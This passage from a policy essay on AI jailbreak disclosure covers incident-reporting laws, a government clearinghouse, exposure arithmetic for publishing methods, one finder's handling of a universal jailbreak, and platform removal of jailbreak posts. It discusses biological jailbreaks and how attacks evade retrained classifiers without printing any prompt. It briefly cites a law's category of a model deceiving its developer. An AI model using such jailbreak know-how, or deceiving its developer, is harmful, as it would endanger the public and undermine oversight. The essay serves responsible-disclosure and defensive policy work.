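Such a procedure would also have involved the other developers. A newsletter from Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and its own. This account is second-hand but fits Anthropic's results. If it is right, the finding applied to the whole industry, and the government restricted one company's models while the others stayed on sale. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all belong to the Forum's agreement, though none of the public accounts mentions anyone using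 it.

Officials might also have considered something short of a shutdown. For example, Anthropic could have sent all security questions to a weaker model for two weeks. That would have annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else.

A procedure would have done less to resolve the underlying disagreement. Anthropic compared the jailbreak with what other models could already do, while officials cared about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed. The severity scales that followed give both sides common terms, but someone still has to decide what a jailbreak should be compared with. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but warns that letting Anthropic set the industry's rules could entrench the company's position.

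A procedure also wouldn't have removed the suspicion about China or the Pentagon dispute, and the government would have kept its export powers. Officials were reportedly demanding a jailbreak-proof model, which a procedure couldn't have given them. Toner and most other experts quoted at the time thought such a model was impossible.

For a biological jailbreak, it makes more sense to restrict first and compare afterwards, because there is no quick patch for a pathogen. The restriction could still be narrow. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, so it knew how to block one subject and keep the rest of the model running. A procedure for biology could require such a block within hours of a confirmed universal jailbreak, and reserve a full shutdown for cases where the block fails.

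### When the law requires a report

The laws aimed at frontier AI did not require Amazon to tell the government about Fable 5. They put duties on a model's developer and generally require a report only after a serious incident. They also put no duty on someone who finds a jailbreak on social media.

| Rule | What has to be reported | Time limit | Does a jailbreak report alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
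| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |
| US clearinghouse under the order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing; participation is voluntary | None | No |
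| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Significant jailbreaks and malicious activity | None stated | Only if Anthropic considers it significant |

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A working jailbreak doesn't count as a serious incident until it has led to one of these outcomes.

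The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering jailbreaks. Each signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if there is good reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A universal biological jailbreak that the developer can't quickly fix could well require an update, because the explanation would usually depend on the safeguards working, but a single narrow jailbreak fixed within a day probably wouldn't. The company is the first to judge whether its explanation still holds, and it has an interest in deciding that it does.

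California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first is injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and the second is injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The third is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single event could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

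A biological jailbreak could lead to the fourth kind of incident, but the developer would have to report it only after the harm occurred. Suppose a developer finds in its logs that a stranger used a jailbreak to get accurate instructions for a weapon. If the stranger hasn't done anything with them, SB 53 doesn't seem to require a report, even though this is when a warning would be most useful. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require one either, because it too applies only to critical safety incidents. The developer can and should still call the police.

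The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. A universal biological jailbreak would arguably have qualified before it hurt anyone. Lawmakers later amended the act, and the version that takes effect in 2027 largely follows California's definitions but keeps the shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

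There is a case for leaving ordinary jailbreaks out of these laws. FAR.AI found hundreds in a single model, and an agency that received all of them would struggle to notice the serious one. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument about broad reporting rules in general, and adds that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports because nobody has yet worked out what happened. Its members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow rules. But a narrow rule could still cover the most important case here while applying to few jailbreaks. It could require developers to report within 72 hours of confirming that a universal jailbreak gives accurate help with biological weapons, whether or not anyone is known to have used it.

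### The clearinghouse and the voluntary tests

Ten days before it restricted Fable 5, the US government set out a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse would find and confirm flaws, decide which were most urgent and help distribute patches.

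The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industry, but did not mention jailbreaks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that important questions remained open. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) lists some of them, including how private companies join and how the clearinghouse will protect sensitive reports.

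Gold Eagle is a poor fit for most jailbreaks. If someone uses a jailbroken model to find a flaw in banking software, the clearinghouse can help the bank patch the flaw but has no obvious role in repairing the model. A biological jailbreak fits even less well, because there is no software to patch and the finance, homeland security and defence departments run Gold Eagle without a health agency. Gold Eagle also differs from the independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed, which would notify every affected developer.

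The same executive order called for a voluntary testing framework by 1 August. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Models would qualify based on tests of their cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not count. The order also specifies that its section on the framework does not authorize compulsory licensing, which is one reason the export controls ten days later were so surprising.

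It is unclear what terms, if any, developers finally accepted. The Gold Eagle announcement in July did not mention the testing framework. By then Anthropic had made its own promises, including to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 shows that officials were already influencing launches without a finished framework.

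Testing before release would solve only part of the problem. The government tested Fable 5 before launch, and Amazon still found something within days that officials considered intolerable. If a jailbreak appears on a forum six months after release, somebody needs to be available to receive the report.

For now, notifying governments of jailbreaks depends mostly on promises. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that the government can test them. It hasn't said which office it would notify about a biological jailbreak. CAISI is the most natural choice, because it already tests Anthropic's models and can try a method on several companies' systems. A developer would do well to agree with CAISI in advance on a contact, a secure way to send the prompt, and a rule for when to call at night.

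## Deciding whether to publish the method

After the developer fixes a jailbreak, it may disagree with the finder about what to tell the public. The developer may prefer to say nothing, while the finder may want credit or think people should know how the safeguards failed.

Someone who only found the method in a forum post has nothing secret to publish. But the developer in the hypothetical 3 March case still has to decide whether to confirm that the posted method worked, and what to do with the stronger version its staff tester wrote.

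### Five levels of detail

| Level of detail | What outsiders learn | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new |
| The fact that a flaw existed | Which model failed, and when | A hint about which models are weak |
| A general description | Roughly what went wrong and how serious it was | An idea of where to start looking |
| The full method, after a repair | Enough to study the failure closely | A starting point for variants, and a method that may work on other models |
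| The full method, at once | Everything, before the repair | A working jailbreak |

Anthropic holds its biology testers to the first level even after a fix, unless it permits them to say more. People who post new jailbreaks on X choose the last level. Disclosure at any level can leave out the model's harmful answers.

### The case for deadlines in software

The usual argument for publishing is that it makes companies repair their products faster. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the model, a public body gives a software company a protected period before publishing a flaw. The company decides when to release a patch, and typically takes longer than is best for society because it pays for the work while its customers suffer much of the damage.

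Suppose attacks do $10,000 of damage a day, and the company bears a fifth of that in complaints and lost sales. It will pay up to $2,000 to finish the patch a day sooner, although doing so would save everyone together $10,000. If publication would raise the damage to $100,000 a day, the company will pay up to $20,000. The public body therefore shortens the protected period to make the company work faster, and in some cases the patch comes out on the day the period ends.

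Arora and colleagues also found that giving a company more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves in the meantime, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, the public body can set a shorter period. But a shorter period sometimes increases the total damage, because other customers can't protect themselves.

Records of software patches support the claim that disclosure speeds up repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

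Disclosure also speeds up attacks. Course notes from Temple University summarise a 2015 study which found that full disclosure made attacks happen sooner and spread them to more of the target systems, though the total number of attacks stayed the same. Even a patch can set off attacks, because it shows attackers what was wrong and many customers are slow to install it. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found a spike in attacks after companies patched flaws that had been secret until then.

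### Which assumptions hold for jailbreaks

AI researchers have borrowed these arguments before. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to produce fake news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also used comparisons with software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected that what holds for software flaws may not hold for AI.

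"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" suggests asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The same questions apply to defenders, who also need an effective defence and a cheap way to get it to everyone. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine.

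Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this happens more often than in software. They were writing about research such as GPT-2, and jailbreaks are a mixed case. A developer can fix all its own servers at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. It also doesn't have to show anyone the new classifier, so a fix shouldn't cause the spike in attacks that follows a software patch.

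The comparison with software vulnerabilities supports publication much less once an attacker has the model's answers. If those answers help someone make a pathogen, the people at risk can't install a patch or switch off a feature, as software users can. Fixes for jailbreaks are also only partial, so a published method remains useful to anyone willing to adapt it.

Another assumption is that attackers would find the flaw without help. In the mathematical model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy: A Hacker's Game*, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. The model treats a software update as the disclosure, so it fits jailbreaks only loosely, but the condition is still useful. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks cheaply for Grok 4.5 but found none for Claude Fable 5, so publishing a method for Grok 4.5 would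 help attackers less than publishing one for Claude Fable 5. The same search found no universal biological jailbreaks for any of the four models, so publishing a jailbreak of that kind is the hardest to justify.

Attackers can also learn from one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. If some of the people who know a method belong to an organised group, a finder can't assume it is safe just because few people know it.

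Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Finders sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this because everyone in a field can use the same reasoning to justify publishing.

Publishing a jailbreak method most helps people who can use it but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Using a jailbreak may require only copying and pasting, but using the biological answer it produces requires laboratory skill. The most worrying readers are therefore trained biologists who are bad at jailbreaking. Many readers of jailbreak forums are probably good at jailbreaking but untrained in biology.

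### Counting exposure

A rough way to compare the choices is to estimate the exposure from each, which is the number of would-be misusers who know the method multiplied by the number of days until the developer fixes it.

| Situation | People who know | Days until repair | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found privately and reported privately | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Found privately and published at once | 200 | 3 | 600 |
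| Already public, nobody reports it | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Already public, somebody reports it | 200 | 3 | 600 |

The five people in the first row are attackers who have found the method independently. Publishing leads to a much faster repair but still produces four times the exposure. It would be the better choice only if the private repair took more than 120 days, the point at which five attackers produce the same 600 attacker-days of exposure as publishing.

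Publishing reduces exposure only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the number of people who know. Here, 40 times as many people know, but the repair is only ten times as fast. Even the tenfold speedup is a generous assumption. If disclosure sped up jailbreak repairs only as much as it sped up software patches in the 2010 research, the repair would take about 12 days instead of three, and the exposure would be 2,400.

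Reporting a jailbreak that is already public cuts the exposure by nine tenths. The proportion would be the same if 20 or 20,000 people knew the jailbreak instead of 200, because the report doesn't add to the number who know.

The finder could instead publish the full method after the private repair. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues described earlier, about one in 16 altered attacks got past a retrained classifier. If 200 people learn the method and each counts as one sixteenth of a person, they add 12.5 to the exposure every day. After 12 days, they have added as much exposure as the entire private repair period.

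If the method also works on a rival's model and the rival never repairs it, that model's exposure over a year is 5 × 365 = 1,825 with the method private and 200 × 365 = 73,000 with it public. Publishing might embarrass the rival into repairing the model, but it would reduce exposure over that year only if the repair came within about nine days. Embarrassing the developer of an open-weight model would not repair the copies people have already downloaded.

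If the method was public from the start, a report to the first developer does not reduce the 73,000 unless that developer passes it on to the rival. If it does, and the rival takes ten days to repair its model, the figure falls to 2,000.

### What the calculation leaves out

The number of people who know a public method usually grows. Suppose a post reaches ten new would-be misusers a day. By the thirtieth day, 300 of them know the method, and total exposure is 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 4,650 person-days. Fixing the flaw on the third day would have kept it to 60. When the audience is growing, an early report matters much more than the table shows.

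Exposure also gives every day equal weight. This makes sense if, as Anthropic expects, an attacker has to keep returning to the model for months. If the attacker can get everything in one session and save the answers, a repair on day three is too late to stop anyone who acted on day one. In the extreme case, only the number of people matters, and publishing a private biological jailbreak would not be worthwhile no matter how much it sped up the repair.

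The calculation weights a bored teenager and a trained virologist equally, and a finder can't tell how many of each will read a post. A single capable attacker could do most of the harm, so the average reader's abilities don't reliably indicate the danger.

These omissions all strengthen the case for reporting quickly or keeping a private method secret, but another omission favours publishing. The calculation covers one jailbreak at a time, while Arora, Telang and Xu's argument concerns how companies behave when they expect disclosure. A developer that knows no finder will ever publish has less reason to hurry with the next repair, so publishing one method could speed up repairs of many later ones. Nobody seems to have measured how large this benefit is for jailbreaks.

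### Whether a fixed deadline suits a jailbreak

The best-known disclosure deadline in software security comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products. The team gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the company releases a fix to users within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. It allows only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The team still uses the 90-day deadline, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

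That list is part of a trial that began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the company, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Tim Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier fixing a component and other companies putting the fix into their products. A similar delay occurs in AI when a cloud company hosts another developer's model.

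In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expresses mixed feelings about the trial. He likes the extra pressure on companies but worries that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also points out that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The same objection would apply if one AI developer published notices about jailbreaks of another's models.

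A 90-day limit is long for a jailbreak, since retraining a classifier usually takes several weeks at most. Project Zero's seven-day rule is a closer comparison for a method that is already on a forum.

It is also harder to tell when a developer has met the deadline, because a repair may block the posted prompt but not a reworded one. The finder and the developer would need to agree on a test in advance, such as whether the original method and a set of new variants still get answers to the confidential questions.

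The most serious difficulty with a deadline is enforcing it. If the developer misses it, publishing a working biological jailbreak would punish the developer but also put the public at risk, and a responsible finder wouldn't do it. The developer knows this, so the threat of publication puts little pressure on it.

A deadline for publishing facts would be more credible. For example, the finder could give the developer 30 days, then announce that a universal biological jailbreak exists, the date the developer received the report, and whether the developer has fixed it. An outside assessor could confirm the severity, which would partly answer Schneier's worry about panic. The prompt would stay private whatever the developer did. If the model is still vulnerable on day 30, the announcement may encourage attackers to search for the method, so the assessor should be able to delay the announcement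 briefly when a fix is nearly ready.

If a jailbreak only produces offensive jokes, there is much less reason to depart from the ordinary practice of publishing the full method after a fix or an agreed date. Publishing it would let other researchers study the method at little risk.

### One finder's decision

Barton-Cooper faced this choice. On 9 September 2025, he began to wonder whether something he had written for a research project at MATS would work as a jailbreak. Within days he confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time. He started reporting it that month wherever he could find a way to, and he emailed SpaceXAI in October.

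In 2026 he published his test results with a very general account of the method and withheld the prompt. He also wrote a fuller private report for developers and government AI institutes that ask for it.

He was unsure how much detail was safe to publish. One reason to publish something was to make more people aware of the weakness. Other researchers had also already published each of the ideas he had combined, and FAR.AI had released its own results at a similar level of detail. But any detail might help an attacker, and even a list of the most vulnerable models shows attackers which ones to target.

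Withholding the prompt looks like the right decision. When he published, the method still worked on several models, including some that anyone can download. Full publication would have given many more people a working jailbreak for models that nobody could repair. The case for publishing the list of vulnerable models is less clear. The list helps attackers choose a target, but it also shows the public which companies have weak safeguards, and attackers could identify the vulnerable models fairly easily by trying each one.

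A finder who reports a jailbreak privately may also not learn whether the report had any effect. Grok models were among the easiest to jailbreak in the autumn of 2025 but resisted the method in later tests. SpaceXAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's email, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. It hasn't confirmed either, so he can't tell which.

### Whether secrecy should ever end

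Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some methods secret permanently. The danger from an old software flaw fades as people install the patch, but an old jailbreak may still work on a downloaded model, on a neglected older version or, with some changes, on the repaired one. Attackers can use a language model to write those changes, much as Peng and colleagues did to train their defences. Secrecy doesn't prevent any of this, but it limits how many people have a method to start from.

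Without the method, outsiders can't test a developer's claim that it has fixed a jailbreak, or that the jailbreak was never serious, so they have to take the developer's word. In the Fable 5 dispute, one outside expert had read Amazon's paper, and Anthropic had chosen her.

Secrecy also slows down research on defences. Peng and colleagues and FAR.AI both relied mainly on jailbreaks that were already public. If finders had kept them all secret, only people inside the companies could have done this work, and the developers with the weakest safeguards would have had less to learn from.

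Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that endless secrecy may lead to more careless publication, because a tester who won't accept it can post the method on X instead, as many do. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products as a warning of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its promises. One case from software doesn't show that testers of biological jailbreaks would do the same, but a developer has little to gain from terms that drive away careful testers.

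Separate rules for the prompt and the facts about it would resolve much of this disagreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want regular statistics on how many jailbreaks each model has had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. They also suggest that developers share collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers, as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. The clearinghouse they propose could store these collections securely, so that vetted researchers could check a developer's claims without anyone publishing a prompt.

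For biological jailbreaks, the developer should be free to keep the full prompt secret indefinitely. It has a much weaker case for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was, and when it was reported and fixed, because those facts give attackers little help once the model is fixed.

In the forum case, the public notice could be short: "In March we received a report of a publicly posted jailbreak that produced some accurate answers about biological threats. We have changed our safeguards, and the posted version no longer works on our models." The developer should give its rivals time to fix their own models before it publishes this notice, since some readers will go looking for the post. The developer has no good reason to release the staff tester's version.

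### Removing the post

The platform can take the original post down while the developer works on a repair. People who have already copied the method keep it, but removal can still greatly reduce exposure. Suppose the post reaches ten new would-be misusers a day and the repair takes 30 days. If the platform removes the post at the end of the third day and nobody else finds a copy, 30 people know the method for the remaining 27 days. The total exposure is 60 + 30 × 27 = 870 person-days, compared with 4,650 if the post stays up.

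That result depends on few people noticing the removal. If the removal starts an argument that immediately sends new people to the copies, each new person adds 27 to the exposure. More than 140 new people would make the removal worse than leaving the post alone.

Platforms sometimes remove whole communities, which is much harder to do quietly. In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the three subreddits from which Shen and colleagues had collected prompts. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the ban came without warning and that people were soon discussing it on X. Reddit cited Rule 8 in its notice, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Users speculated about the reason, but there is no clear evidence that Reddit was responding to a dangerous jailbreak.

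A ban like this removes many posts at once and makes the method harder for casual readers to find. But developers and well-meaning users also lose a place to see what is circulating, and some members will probably move to closed groups, which are harder for developers to monitor. If a forum contains mostly old or harmless jailbreaks, losing that visibility may do more harm than leaving the posts up.

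Reddit has acted against communities over hazardous material before. *Reddit Bans 'Watch People Die' Subreddit After New Zealand Mosque Video* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that it removed two forums after users shared copies of the Christchurch mosque shooting video. Copies spread widely elsewhere, and Facebook reported removing 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours, including about 1.2 million that it blocked during upload.

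Automatic matching helped Facebook catch so many copies of the video because copies tend to resemble the original. Platforms could use similar software to find the exact text of a jailbreak, but users can reword a prompt in minutes or post it as an image. A platform would also have to store the prompt to search for it, and the developer might not want to share the staff tester's stronger version with the platform.

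The finder should send the report to the developer before using the platform's private reporting button, because a moderator may delete the post before anyone has recorded it, leaving the developer with a report and a dead link. The platform should keep a restricted copy of anything it removes as a suspected biological jailbreak and send it to the developer, because the moderator may be the only person who reports it.
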